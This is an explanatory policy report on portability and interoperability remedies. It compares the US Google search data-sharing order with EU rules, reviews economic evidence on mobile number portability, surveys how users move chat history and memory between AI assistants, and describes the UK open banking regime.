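In the United States, Google faces a similar duty to share data under a court order. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. In September 2025 he ordered remedies that will last six years. Google must give "qualified competitors" certain data from its search index (its stored catalogue of web pages) and from users' interactions with its results, but no advertising data, Fortune (2025) reported. It must also supply those competitors with search results and search ads that they can show to their own users.

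Judge Mehta's reasoning differs from the Commission's. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, he treated the scale Google gained through its illegal conduct as a benefit the court could take away. The DMA applies to Google regardless of how it gained its scale.

The American order also bans exclusive distribution contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order*. Phone manufacturers in the United States can therefore install ChatGPT beside Gemini. But the order does not make Google open Android features to other assistants, so Google still decides which features ChatGPT can use.

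| | EU decision on search data | US remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A gatekeeper's standing duty | A finding of illegal monopoly |
| Recipients | Rival search engines, including AI chatbots with search | "Qualified competitors", which can include AI companies |
| Data | Anonymised ranking, query, click and view data | Parts of the search index and user-interaction data |
| Other help | None | Search results and ads to show users |
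| Privacy | Method set by the Commission | Safeguards from a technical committee |
| Start | January 2027 | After 45 days' notice to Google and the court |

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Judge Mehta to suspend the data-sharing requirement during the appeal. It argued that the order would help AI companies such as OpenAI and expose trade secrets that it could not recover even if it won the appeal, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). On 7 May Judge Mehta refused because sharing was still months away and its harm was still unknown. MLex (2026) reported that the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

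The government has also appealed, asking the court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other companies that distribute its search engine, a practice Judge Mehta had allowed, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has also complained to the trial court that the government's plans for carrying out the remedies go beyond Judge Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Unless an EU court intervenes, a chatbot developer that operates in both the EU and the US will probably receive European search data first.

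## What phone number portability did to prices and switching

The European Commission has ordered Google to give rivals access to Android, but they will not get it until 2027, so nobody can measure its effect on competition yet. Phone companies have had a comparable duty for much longer. Under number portability, they must let customers keep their number when they change operator. Singapore introduced a limited version for mobile phones in 1997, Britain and the Netherlands followed in 1999, and a directive made it a right across the EU from July 2003. Economists have since estimated the effect of portability on prices in many countries.

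### How a number moves between operators

Operators originally held numbers in blocks, so the digits showed which network should receive a call. In the United States, the three digits after 800 in a toll-free number identified the long-distance company. A mail-order firm that left AT&T therefore had to give up the number it had printed in its catalogues and advertisements.

With portability, networks look up the number in a database that lists its current operator. Some early systems instead had the old operator forward each call. Forwarding cost little to set up but more per call, and customers still depended on the operator they had left.

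Olivo, Flores and Bañez (2025), in *Competition Impact Assessment of the Mobile Number Portability Act (RA No. 11202)*, described the process in the Philippines, where it began in September 2021:

1. The customer asks the old operator for a nine-digit code, which is valid for 15 days.
2. The old operator checks with a clearing house, a company that handles transfers for all operators, that the customer has no unpaid bill and has not moved the number in the last 60 days.
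3. The customer gives the code to the new operator, which sends the request to the clearing house.
4. The clearing house processes the transfer, and the new operator activates the number, in some cases on a new SIM card.

The transfer is free for the customer, and the operators must complete it within 48 hours of the application to the new one.

Without portability, the company owner from the earlier example would have to tell every customer and supplier about a new number and reprint the invoices, and would lose calls from anyone who missed the news. The old operator can therefore charge more than its rivals. *Mobile Number Portability in Europe* (Buehler, Dewenter and Haucap, 2005) explains that customers will leave only if the price difference exceeds the cost of switching.

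### What switching costs do in theory

Switching costs don't necessarily raise prices, because firms also compete for the customers they expect to capture. The economist Paul Klemperer analysed this in the 1980s with two-period models. Suppose an operator spends $20 to serve a customer in each period, and a customer who changes operator between the periods loses $30 in time and trouble.

In the second period, a rival must charge at least $20 to cover its costs. The customer's current operator can therefore charge up to $50, because switching would cost the customer $20 plus $30 of trouble. That gives the operator a profit of up to $30 per customer. In the first period, when nobody has an operator yet, firms will give up as much as $30 to win a customer, so competition pushes the price down to minus $10. The customer pays $40 over the two periods, which equals the cost of providing the service.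 In a later survey of the theory, Klemperer and Joseph Farrell described this pattern as a bargain followed by a rip-off. In mobile phones, the bargain was often a cheap handset.

The table shows what happens if portability cuts the switching cost to $10.

| | Switching cost of $30 | Switching cost of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| New customer, first period | −$10 | $10 |
| New customer, second period | $50 | $30 |
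| New customer, total | $40 | $40 |
| Inherited customer, second period | $50 | $30 |

Portability changes when new customers pay but not how much they pay in total. It saves $20 for an inherited customer, who signed up when there was only one supplier, such as a state telephone monopoly, and never received the discount that competing suppliers offer new customers. Portability should therefore lower prices most where an incumbent did not have to compete for its customers. It also helps anyone who later finds that another operator suits them better.

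Business software has a similar problem. Companies that chose Slack before AI agents existed could hardly have negotiated a discount in return for later limits on how outside agents could use their messages.

In theory, the effect of switching costs on prices is less clear when firms must charge old and new customers the same price. Suppose a firm has 100 locked-in customers, each costing $20 to serve, and its rival charges $20. If the firm charges $50, it makes a $3,000 profit now but attracts no new customers. If it charges just under $20, it makes no profit now but wins the newcomers, each worth $30 in profit in the next period. The low price is more profitable if there are more than 100 newcomers. Switching costs can therefore keep prices down in a fast-growing market, and portability could raise prices by reducing those costs.

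### Prices in two American markets

Viard tested the theory in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* using American toll-free numbers, which became portable on 1 May 1993. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred long-distance companies from charging new customers less than existing ones. Because of this rule and the rapid growth in toll-free traffic, portability might have raised prices.

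Viard analysed 219 AT&T contracts for large companies' phone services, issued or revised between 1990 and 1994. The contracts that did not include toll-free calls served as a control group, because customers could already keep their ordinary numbers when they switched long-distance companies.

After portability, average voice prices were 4.4% lower. Toll-free calls made up about 31% of the average contract, so Viard estimated that the price of toll-free calls alone fell by about 14%. Prices for toll-free service sold separately fell by a similar amount at AT&T and its rival MCI. Prices in the control group did not change significantly. The largest contracts, whose customers probably found it hardest to change numbers, had the largest price cuts.

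The FCC also let customers cancel their existing AT&T contracts when portability began, which may explain part of the price drop. It is less likely to explain the price cuts for separately sold services, which customers could buy without a long commitment. This study is the strongest of the price studies because it has a control group, although it covers business customers in only one market. Viard also noted that the technology had been available since 1987. A court ruling that the technology belonged to AT&T, the company with the most customers to lose, delayed portability by six years.

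American mobile operators had to offer portability from November 2003. *The economic impact of wireless number portability* (Park, 2011) found that prices fell by 0.97% for the plans with the fewest minutes, 4.84% for medium plans and 6.81% for the largest. The saving was $0.19 a month on the smallest plans and $10.29 on the largest. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Park concluded that operators had charged more to groups of customers with high switching costs. Changing numbers probably inconvenienced heavy callers more because more people knew their old number.

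Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, used similar data from January 2003 to June 2004 and estimated that prices fell by an average of 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. The estimate depends heavily on a few months of data, dropping to 2.1% without the first two months and the last one. They also had no control group like Viard's, because every American city they studied got portability on the same day.

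Number portability also seems to have helped customers move to better networks, a benefit that average prices don't capture. Verizon had the best-rated network and AT&T's mobile business had the worst, and they cut prices by almost the same amount (5.6% and 5.7%). Yet Verizon's market share rose by 1.3 percentage points in the average city, while AT&T's fell by 4.2 points. Some AT&T customers had apparently tolerated poor service to keep their numbers.

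### Prices and switching across countries

Other countries introduced portability at different times and with different rules, so economists can compare them. Lyons (2010), in *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices*, studied 30 countries between 1999 and early 2006, measuring price by operators' average revenue per minute. In countries whose rules required a transfer within five days, portability cut prices by 7.7% to 9.0% after about a year, and by an estimated 12.4% to 14.5% in the long run. It had no significant effect in countries that allowed more time.

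Lyons (2006), in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability*, earlier found a similar split in churn, the share of customers who disconnect from their operator in a given period. Churn in countries with fast transfers rose by 13.6% in the short run and 34.7% in the long run, but did not change significantly in the others. Churn is an imperfect measure of switching because it includes people who gave up their phones.

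Lyons lacked comparable data on transfer fees and on other telephone regulation. A regulator strict enough to require two-hour transfers may also have imposed other rules that lowered prices. The difference between fast and slow countries may therefore overstate the effect of transfer speed.

Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, examined 47 operators in 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2006 and estimated that portability lowered prices by at least 4.15%. They also estimated how demand responded to price, using changes in operators' costs to separate the effect of price from other influences. From this they calculated that consumers gained at least €2.15 per person per quarter, or about €880 million a quarter across the 15 countries. Portability accounted for about 15% of the total improvement in consumer welfare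 during the period.

### Why speed, fees and the first request mattered

Countries with similar legal rights to portability had very different results. The table uses figures from Buehler and colleagues, except for Finland's five-day limit, which comes from Lyons. Most of the transfer times date from 2005.

| Country | Fee to the customer | Time to transfer | Months in force by August 2004 | Numbers moved, as a share of subscribers |
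|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | None | 5 days | 13 | 20.8% |
| Ireland | None | 2 hours | 13 | 4.1% |
| Britain | Usually none | 5–7 days (a month in 1999) | 68 | 5.6% |
| Netherlands | Up to €9 | 4 days (two months in 1999) | 65 | 6.9% |
| Germany | €22.50–€29.95 | 6 days | 22 | 0.6% |

Transfer speed mattered partly because, according to Buehler and colleagues, customers could not make or receive calls on a number while it was being transferred. Few companies would accept a week without calls to save a few euros a month. After the average transfer time in Britain fell from 25 days to five, the share of switching households that kept their number rose from 12% to 18%, and the share among switching businesses rose from about half to 80%.

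High transfer fees act as a switching cost. In the two-period example, a €25 fee would let the old operator charge almost €25 more before customers left. Two small German providers at first asked for €116 per transfer, until the regulator stepped in. German customers also had to wait until their contracts ended, so the fee was not the only obstacle there. Customers in Ireland, Spain and Britain usually paid nothing, yet far fewer people moved their numbers there than in Finland.

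Buehler and colleagues opposed free number transfers because each transfer costs the operators money, and some people would transfer a number even if keeping it was worth less to them than that cost. They recommended a cap on the fee, starting from the average cost of a transfer with the most efficient technology. The cap would stop the old operator from using the fee to hold on to customers, while letting it recover its costs.

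How many customers switch also depends on which operator they have to contact first. In Britain customers had to start with the old operator, which had no reason to hurry and could use the conversation to offer a discount for staying. In Ireland they started with the new operator, which wanted the transfer to succeed. By August 2004, about 4% of Irish subscribers had moved a number in just over a year, compared with 5.6% of British subscribers in more than five and a half years. Britain has since solved much of this problem by letting customers get a transfer code from the old operator by text message, without speaking to anyone, since July 2019. Philippine law also requires a code from the old operator, but bans operators from persuading customers to delay or cancel a transfer.

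### When portability helps the largest operators

Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006), in *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs*, argued that number portability can help large companies instead of the new ones lawmakers often expect it to help. Many operators charged less for calls within their own network than for calls to other networks. Suppose those calls cost 5 cents and 15 cents a minute, and people call others at random. A customer of a network with 60% of the market pays an average of 9 cents a minute, while a customer of a network with 20% pays 13 cents. Someone who talks for 300 minutes a month would save $12 a month by moving from the smaller network to the larger one, and portability lets them keep their number when they switch.

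Shi and colleagues expected portability to lower prices but argued that it could also make the market more concentrated, citing evidence from Hong Kong, which introduced mobile portability in March 1999. Customers could therefore gain at first, but greater concentration might later weaken the competition that had lowered prices. *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry*, a study of Chile's 2012 reform, found that average prices fell by 7.2%, mainly because operators cut the price of plans for calls within their own networks.

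Portability did not give a new company a lasting advantage in the Philippines. DITO entered the market in 2021 against two established operators, Smart and Globe. It gained many customers through transfers in the first ten months, but its gains then shrank. By December 2024 Smart had received 67% of all transfers, according to Olivo and colleagues.

Only 71,704 people had moved a number by then, fewer than 0.05% of registered numbers. The operators were paying for a system that could handle 10 million transfers a year but handled about 22,000. Portability can restrain prices even when few people use it, because operators know that their customers could leave. But about 80% of the 452 people in the study's survey knew nothing about the portability law, so operators had less reason to worry about losing customers. Of those who did not know about the law, 31% said they would probably have switched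 if they had known.

Operators can also agree not to compete for transfers. In 2025 South Korea's competition authority fined the country's three mobile carriers a total of $78.5 million after finding that they had coordinated from 2015 to 2022 to prevent any one of them from gaining or losing too many customers. Customers could still legally move their numbers throughout that period, but the carriers had stopped giving them much reason to do so.

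### Port-out fraud

Quick number transfers can also help impostors. In port-out fraud, a criminal collects a victim's personal details, poses as the victim with a new operator and asks it to transfer the number. In a SIM swap, the criminal persuades the victim's existing operator to move the number to another SIM card. Either way, the victim's phone loses service, and the criminal receives the text-message codes that banks and email providers use to confirm logins and reset passwords.

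The FBI received 320 complaints about SIM swapping from 2018 through 2020, with losses of about $12 million. In 2021 alone, it received 1,611 complaints, with losses of more than $68 million, or about $42,000 per complaint. In 2024, it received 982 complaints, with losses of about $26 million. These figures are only a rough guide to port-out fraud because they count SIM swapping and exclude unreported cases.

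Regulators responded by requiring more identity checks. Australia has required them before a transfer since 2020. An operator can, for example, send a code to the customer's phone, which an impostor with only the victim's personal details would not receive. In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules that require American mobile operators to verify customers securely before moving a number, notify them immediately of any transfer request and let them lock their numbers for free. It later postponed the July 2024 compliance date.

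The Philippines requires a 60-day gap between transfers, partly to prevent fraud, but the gap also keeps dissatisfied customers with their new operator. A code sent by text adds only a few minutes, so a regulator can reduce fraud and still keep transfers fast.

The price gains from portability are probably much larger than these losses. If 10 million American subscribers saved the $5.40 a month that Chen and colleagues estimated, they would save about $650 million a year. But each person saves little, while a fraud victim can lose everything in a bank account. An operator could also use the risk of fraud as an excuse to delay customers who want to leave. Common rules for all operators make that harder. On Android, by contrast, Google will help decide which rival assistants are safe enough to use the most powerful features.

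### How an agent's data differs from a phone number

A phone number is much easier to move than the data an agent needs. It is a short string of digits in a format every operator already uses, and a transfer mainly changes the database entry showing which operator serves it. The customer's voicemail and call records can stay behind. A company's Slack archive contains years of messages, files and access rights, and a rival product may have no equivalent for some of them. The archive also includes messages from colleagues and suppliers who may not want another company to have them. An AI assistant's memory of its user has no standard format. A regulator can test a transferred number by calling it, but checking that an exported archive is complete would take much more effort.

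The price estimates are therefore a poor forecast of how portability would affect AI agent prices. The findings on speed, fees and the first request are more likely to carry over, because they concern how a company behaves when it must help its customers leave. For example, a supplier that took 30 days to export a company's messages would discourage customers from leaving, much as a slow phone operator does.

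Number portability also applies only to customers who leave. Glean's customers wanted to keep Slack and let Glean's software use their messages. The closest telephone equivalent to that access is interconnection, which requires networks to connect calls between their customers. Portability depends on interconnection, because without it a customer who changed operator could keep the same number but would receive no calls from people on the old network.

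## Moving memory and chat history between AI assistants

Someone who switches AI assistants after two years of daily use may leave behind thousands of conversations, the assistant's notes about their work and its links to their other accounts. In December 2025, *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* (Bendinelli, 2025) reported that most chatbots let users export data but none let them import it. Within four months, Anthropic and Google both offered import tools, although no law required them to.

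### What a long-time user builds up

Much of the information an assistant stores about its user is plain text. A saved memory is a short note, such as "pays suppliers on the 15th", that the assistant can use in later conversations. Text is easy to move, but an assistant that carries out tasks also depends on account connections and settings that are harder to move.

| What the user has built up | Can the user export it? | Can a rival use it? |
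|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Yes, usually as a file of structured text | Gemini and Meta AI import them, and ChatGPT can consult an uploaded file |
| Saved memories | Yes, by asking the assistant to write them out | Yes, as pasted text |
| Inferred preferences | Only those the assistant writes out | In part |
| Files and images | Yes, if the user kept or can download them | Only after the user uploads them again |
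| Connected accounts, such as email | No | No, the user must approve each connection again |
| Workflows, such as instructions for a monthly task | Some, as folders of text | Between Claude and ChatGPT, with extra steps |
| Permissions, such as a spending limit | No | No, the user must set them again |

Connected accounts are hard to move because a service issues each access token to one particular app, and a token that worked for any company holding a copy would be dangerous. The settings around the token could be easier to move. Bendinelli pointed out that most assistants now connect to other services through MCP, so a user could in principle carry over a list of connections and rules such as "may read email but not send it".

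### What the four companies' tools do

Anthropic and Google let users import memories from rival assistants without the rivals' help. The new assistant supplies a prompt, the user pastes it into the old assistant, and the old assistant writes out what it knows. With the prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user asks the old assistant to list every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible, and then to confirm that the list is complete. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries.

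This method needs no API, but the old assistant may omit an entry or invent one, and any confirmation it gives comes from the same model and may also be wrong. The old provider could also instruct its assistant to refuse the request. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work.

Google's tool also imports conversations. It launched on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026), and Google was still promoting it in November in *ICYMI* (2026). Meta also accepts chat files from other services, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026).

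| Assistant | Getting data out | Bringing data in |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ZIP file with chat history; the settings menu offers no export for Business or Enterprise accounts | An uploaded chat file serves as reference in one conversation; the desktop app imports workflows from Claude |
| Claude | Chat file, and memories as text | Pasted memories, on every plan |
| Gemini | Through Takeout, Google's general download service | Pasted memories, and up to five ZIP files a day of at most 5 GB each |
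| Meta AI | HTML or JSON file | Chat files from other services |

ChatGPT does less with imported conversations than Gemini does, but more than Claude, which accepts only memories. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that uploading an exported file does not recreate the old chats, even when the file comes from another ChatGPT account. Saved memories, custom instructions and GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) do not transfer either.

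The difference between ChatGPT and Gemini probably reflects who gains from switching. An import tool helps the company that builds it win customers, and ChatGPT has more users to lose than any rival. Anthropic advertises its import tool in *Switch to Claude without starting over* with the promise that "your first conversation feels like your hundredth". Export tools help competitors, and companies offer them largely because privacy law gave users a right to their data.

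### One owner's switch from ChatGPT to Gemini

Suppose the company owner from the earlier examples has used a personal ChatGPT account for two years. The owner has connections to email and accounting software, a custom GPT that checks invoices against contracts, and a rule that ChatGPT must ask before paying more than €500. The owner now wants to move to Gemini.

1. The owner requests an export in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* allows up to seven days for it to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours.
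2. The owner copies Google's prompt into ChatGPT and pastes the resulting list of memories into Gemini.
3. The owner uploads the ZIP file to Gemini, which may need a day to process it. The old conversations then appear in Gemini's chat list, and the owner can continue them.
4. The owner uploads contracts and photographed invoices again, because Google imports only the text of chats.
5. The owner approves new connections to the email and accounting services, if Gemini supports them.
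6. The owner rebuilds the invoice checker from its written instructions and sets the payment rule again.

The first three steps take little effort, apart from the waiting. The last three take longer and matter more for an agent that pays invoices. After step 3, Gemini can read a chat in which the owner explained that the printer sends its invoices in two parts, but it cannot open the contract discussed in that chat. The payment rule is the riskiest thing to overlook. The imported chats may well include the sentence "ask me before paying more than €500", but that sentence does not limit payments the way a setting does.

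According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the import tool works only with personal accounts, so business users who sign in through a company Google account cannot use it. In April 2026 that page also excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, although Google has offered the tools to British users, according to its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. People in the EU had a strong legal right to take their chats out of ChatGPT but could not use Google's tool to bring them into Gemini.

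Moving to Claude would have been quicker, because the owner could import the memories in minutes on any plan, but the conversations would not have transferred. *換AI不用重教一次* (蘇, 2026), a guide in the Taiwanese magazine *Business Next*, shows that leaving Claude for ChatGPT takes the most work. Claude first emails a file that contains only download links. The user then downloads the archive, asks Claude to condense it into a single document, uploads that to ChatGPT and asks it to save the useful facts. The guide's prompt tells Claude to date every price and not to record its own suggestions as the user's decisions. Skills, which are folders of instructions for a type of task, move more easily through ChatGPT's desktop app. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, only the organisation's primary owner can export the data.

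### How much memory matters

Writers disagree about how much memory matters. Bendinelli wrote that ChatGPT's memory "might drastically change the experience of a service", while Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* called chatbots "perfectly functional" without it. Neither measured the effect. Anthropic's and Google's help pages give no figures for how many people import their data or stay afterwards.

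Memory could keep people using a worse assistant. Suppose a business owner's current assistant handles 80 of 100 tasks well because it knows the business, while a rival with a better model handles 75 without that knowledge and 90 with it. An owner who tries both for a week would keep the current one. A researcher could measure the effect of memory by giving a new assistant the same tasks with and without the user's imported memory, then having people grade the answers without knowing which is which.

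*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, on the Mozilla.ai blog, reports that benchmark scores double when a model runs inside its provider's own software and keeps its hidden working state. This result concerns a model's progress on a task rather than its knowledge of a user, so it is weak evidence about the value of chat history. But it suggests that the software around a model can greatly affect an agent's work.

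### What GDPR Article 20 and DMA Article 6(9) require

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people receive personal data they provided to a company in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and pass it to another company. They can also ask the first company to send it directly to the second, where this is technically feasible. The right has applied since 2018 and covers AI assistants from companies of any size, but only for data that the company processes by automated means and on the basis of consent or a contract.

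Article 20 requires the old provider to release data but does not require the new one to accept it. Under an accompanying recital, companies need not adopt compatible systems. Most companies have responded by letting users download their data, and direct transfer between AI services "typically remains a work in progress, with few exceptions", according to Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026).

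Article 6(9) of the DMA goes further, but it binds only gatekeepers. They must give users, and any third party a user authorises, free, continuous, real-time access to the data the user provided and the data generated by the user's activity on the designated service. With such access, a user could run ChatGPT and Gemini side by side for a month, and each new ChatGPT conversation would reach Gemini as it happened.

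| Data | GDPR Article 20 | DMA Article 6(9), if it covered the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the user typed and files they uploaded | Yes | Yes |
| A memory the user asked the assistant to save | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant's replies | Uncertain, though providers usually export them | Probably |
| A preference the provider inferred | Usually not | Open to dispute |
| Conversations after the request | Needs a new request | Yes, continuously |

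In their guidance on Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities treat a record of someone's activity as data that person provided, but treat the conclusions a company draws from it as inferred data. An assistant's memory mixes the two. "Pays suppliers on the 15th" may be something the user said, while "gets impatient with long answers" is the assistant's conclusion.

As of July 2026, Article 6(9) did not help users of AI assistants because the Commission had not designated any AI assistants. The DMA lists virtual assistants among the services the Commission can designate. Bendinelli thought ChatGPT probably exceeds the main user thresholds of 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission would still have to decide whether to designate all of ChatGPT or only a part, such as its shopping feature or browser agent. The Open Markets Institute,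 a research and advocacy group, has asked the Commission to designate virtual assistants and chatbots.

Google and Meta are already gatekeepers for other services. A user could argue that conversations with Meta AI inside WhatsApp are data generated by using WhatsApp, which the Commission has designated. Meta could reply that Meta AI is a separate service that appears there. Meta lists the Meta AI app and website, its Vibes app and its AI glasses as sources covered by its AI export, but not WhatsApp.

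### Grounds for withholding inferences and other people's data

Privacy laws give providers several grounds for withholding data. *The Present and Future of Data Portability* (Zweifel-Keegan, Woodall et al., 2024) notes that Article 20 of the GDPR may not cover inferred data and does not apply where a company relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent or a contract. Colorado's privacy law does not limit portability by the source of the data. It does protect trade secrets, but a provider must still hand over as much data as it can without revealing them.

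The trade secret argument is weak for memories written as ordinary sentences. A competitor learns nothing about how the model works from a note that the user dislikes long answers. The argument would be stronger for a score that combined hundreds of signals using a method the provider had spent years refining. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* similarly would exclude training data and model weights from portability but include personal data that a provider uses to customise the assistant for a user.

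Other people's data is a better reason for caution. The owner's chats may include a supplier's bank details or an employee's illness, and under Article 20, portability must not harm the rights of others. The EU guidance lets users move such details for their own purposes but forbids the new provider to use them for its own. According to Google's import page, imported chats help improve its services, including by training AI models, although users can delete them. The employee never agreed to that use and probably would not know about it.

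Withholding whole conversations would protect the employee but defeat the purpose of the transfer. Selective Memory, a tool from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, instead lets users choose which conversations to keep and what to black out. It first searches a ChatGPT or Claude export, on the user's own device, for words and patterns that suggest health, money or location. Tech and Social Cohesion noted that the tool requires installing Python and reviewing conversations one by one, which few people with two years of chats would do. Word matching would also miss a sensitive remark phrased in an unusual way.

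### Developers' experience with gatekeepers' tools

If the Commission designated an AI assistant, rivals would still have to get through the gatekeeper's approval process. For *Interoperability and the DMA in Action*, Kirkwood (2024) interviewed developers who had sought access to gatekeepers' Article 6(9) portability tools. None of them had managed to use any tool except Google's, because the other gatekeepers had unclear approval procedures and did not answer them.

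Even Google's tool required a security assessment that cost money, took a long time and involved submitting redundant information. One developer said it did not "add much value". Most interviewees wanted an independent body to do the checking but did not want a common technical standard yet. The interviews took place within the first year of the rules, and some gatekeepers had already announced improvements. A year later, Bendinelli called compliance "still far from perfect" but saw progress.

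Exported data is not always useful. Kirkwood cites a 2019 study by Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg, which found that exported Facebook data was largely useless for building competing products because it was too specific to Facebook and left out most interactions between users. Chat logs should transfer better, since a conversation with an assistant makes sense without data from other users' accounts. Gemini can already read ChatGPT's files, which suggests that the format is a small obstacle.

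### The Data Transfer Initiative and the harder problem of agents

The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit whose members include Apple and Google, builds tools for moving personal data. It worked with Inflection, the company behind the Pi assistant, on a common format for conversations that covers messages, context and metadata. Its *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) describes a plan to use the format for direct transfers between companies' servers, so that users would not have to download a file. The initiative also runs a registry that vets companies before they receive people's data, which resembles the independent check that Kirkwood's developers wanted.

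Companies can ignore all of this because taking part is voluntary. Kirkwood blamed the Initiative's slow progress largely on its reliance on voluntary commitments. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists hard-to-use tools, incompatible systems and a lack of trust between services as the main barriers. Meanwhile, developers are working around the companies. Context-use, an open-source tool from the start-up Fabric, turns a user's ChatGPT archive into background material for an agent on the user's own computer, so the agent does not need to log in to the ChatGPT account.

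A common chat format would solve only part of the problem for agents. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that gives it tools, memory, files and limits on what it may do. Personal data can be stored in any of these parts, and companies do not always document where. The Initiative called progress so far "inconsistent and very incomplete". It added that selling the model and harness as one product makes the data harder to separate but gives regulators a single company to hold responsible.

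Some of what an agent has built up may be impossible to move. If the owner's agent has spent three days matching a year of payments to invoices, it can summarize its findings for a new agent. According to the Mozilla.ai post, such a summary can preserve conclusions and selected context, but the new model has to reconstruct the reasoning behind them. The owner would do better to let the old agent finish the year's accounts before switching.

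## Open banking in Britain and elsewhere

Since January 2018, British bank customers have had the kind of access right that Glean's customers lacked with Slack. Under this system, known as open banking, customers keep their account, and the bank must let a firm they choose read its records or start payments from it. Open banking already provides much of what an AI agent needs when another company holds the data.

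### The 2017 order

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, began investigating retail banking in November 2014. In August 2016 it concluded that the older and larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. Only about 3% of personal customers and 4% of business customers switched banks in a year. The CMA can impose remedies after this type of investigation without finding that any firm broke the law. Its remedy was *The Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017*.

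The order's data-sharing rules apply to the nine largest providers of current accounts: AIB, Bank of Ireland, Barclays, Danske Bank, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest (then RBS) and Santander. They had to set up and fund a body, now called Open Banking Limited, to write common standards that anyone could use for free. One standard covered public information, such as branch locations and overdraft charges, and the other covered customers' transactions and payments. The banks had to support the second standard by 13 January 2018, without charging for access.

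Banks that write the rules for their rivals' access have a reason to write them slowly or badly. Pinsent Masons' *CMA order puts onus on industry to set detail of open banking* noted that the order left the details to the banks. The CMA's safeguard was an independent trustee, whom the banks appointed with the CMA's approval. The trustee drew up the timetable and could give the banks binding written directions.

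The work was slow and troubled even with a trustee. The first trustee resigned in 2021 after an independent inquiry criticised how the new body was run. According to the CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*, only six of the nine banks had finished the agreed roadmap by January 2023, five years after the first deadline, although the roadmap had grown. In June 2023 the CMA was still writing to Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks about an unfinished payment feature.

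The EU's second payment services directive (PSD2), which Britain adopted while it was still a member, took effect on the same day as the banks' deadline. It requires every provider of payment accounts to give authorised firms access when the customer consents, and a bank cannot make the firm sign a contract first. The CMA's order also required a common API, but only from the nine largest banks.

### One request, from consent to expiry

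If the company owner from the earlier examples wants an agent to check which invoices the company has paid, the agent's developer must first register as an account information provider with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, or work through a firm that is already registered.

1. The agent's app tells the owner which data it wants, such as balances and a year of transactions, and the owner chooses a bank.
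2. The developer's server contacts the bank's API and proves its identity with a digital certificate, which the bank can check against a directory of regulated firms.
3. The app passes the owner to the bank's own app. The owner logs in there, reads the request and selects the accounts to share. The developer never sees the password.
4. The bank issues an access token that covers only those accounts and types of data.
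5. The agent sends the token with each request. It can ask all nine banks for transactions in the same format.
6. Every 90 days the developer must ask the owner to reconfirm. If the owner does not, the developer has to stop collecting data. The owner can also cancel the access earlier, through the developer or the bank.

Amazon objected to Muse over stored logins and an agent that did not identify itself. Steps 2 and 3 deal with both objections. The owner also depends much less on the bank's goodwill than Glean's customers did on Slack's, because the bank cannot change the terms of access on its own.

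Paying an invoice requires a separate permission, and the firm that sends the instruction needs authorisation as a payment initiation provider. The firm sends the amount and payee to the bank, and the owner approves the payment in the bank's app. For repeated payments, the owner can instead approve a variable recurring payment, a standing permission with limits on each payment and on the total for a period. The nine banks have to offer this free only for "sweeping", which moves money between a customer's own accounts. This free access would let the agent move spare cash into savings every night but not pay a printer's invoice.

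### Who pays when money goes missing

British law divides payment fraud into unauthorised fraud, where a criminal gets into the account and moves the money, and authorised fraud, where the criminal tricks the customer into sending it. An AI agent could also pay the wrong amount without anyone committing fraud.

| What happened | Who refunds the owner | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal used the owner's account through a payment initiation provider | The owner's bank, normally by the end of the next working day | The bank, or the provider if the failure was the provider's |
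| A criminal tricked the owner into paying | The owner's bank, up to £85,000, if the company is small enough to qualify | The sending and receiving banks, half each |
| The agent paid an old version of a real invoice | No clear rule | Depends on the contract with the developer, and on whether the printer returns the money |

The bank refunds the account owner first in both fraud cases, so the owner does not have to work out which firm was at fault. This probably helped people trust unfamiliar apps. The equal split of the refund cost leaves out the payment initiation provider, which only passes on the instruction. A bank can therefore lose money on a payment that another firm started and that earned the bank no fee.

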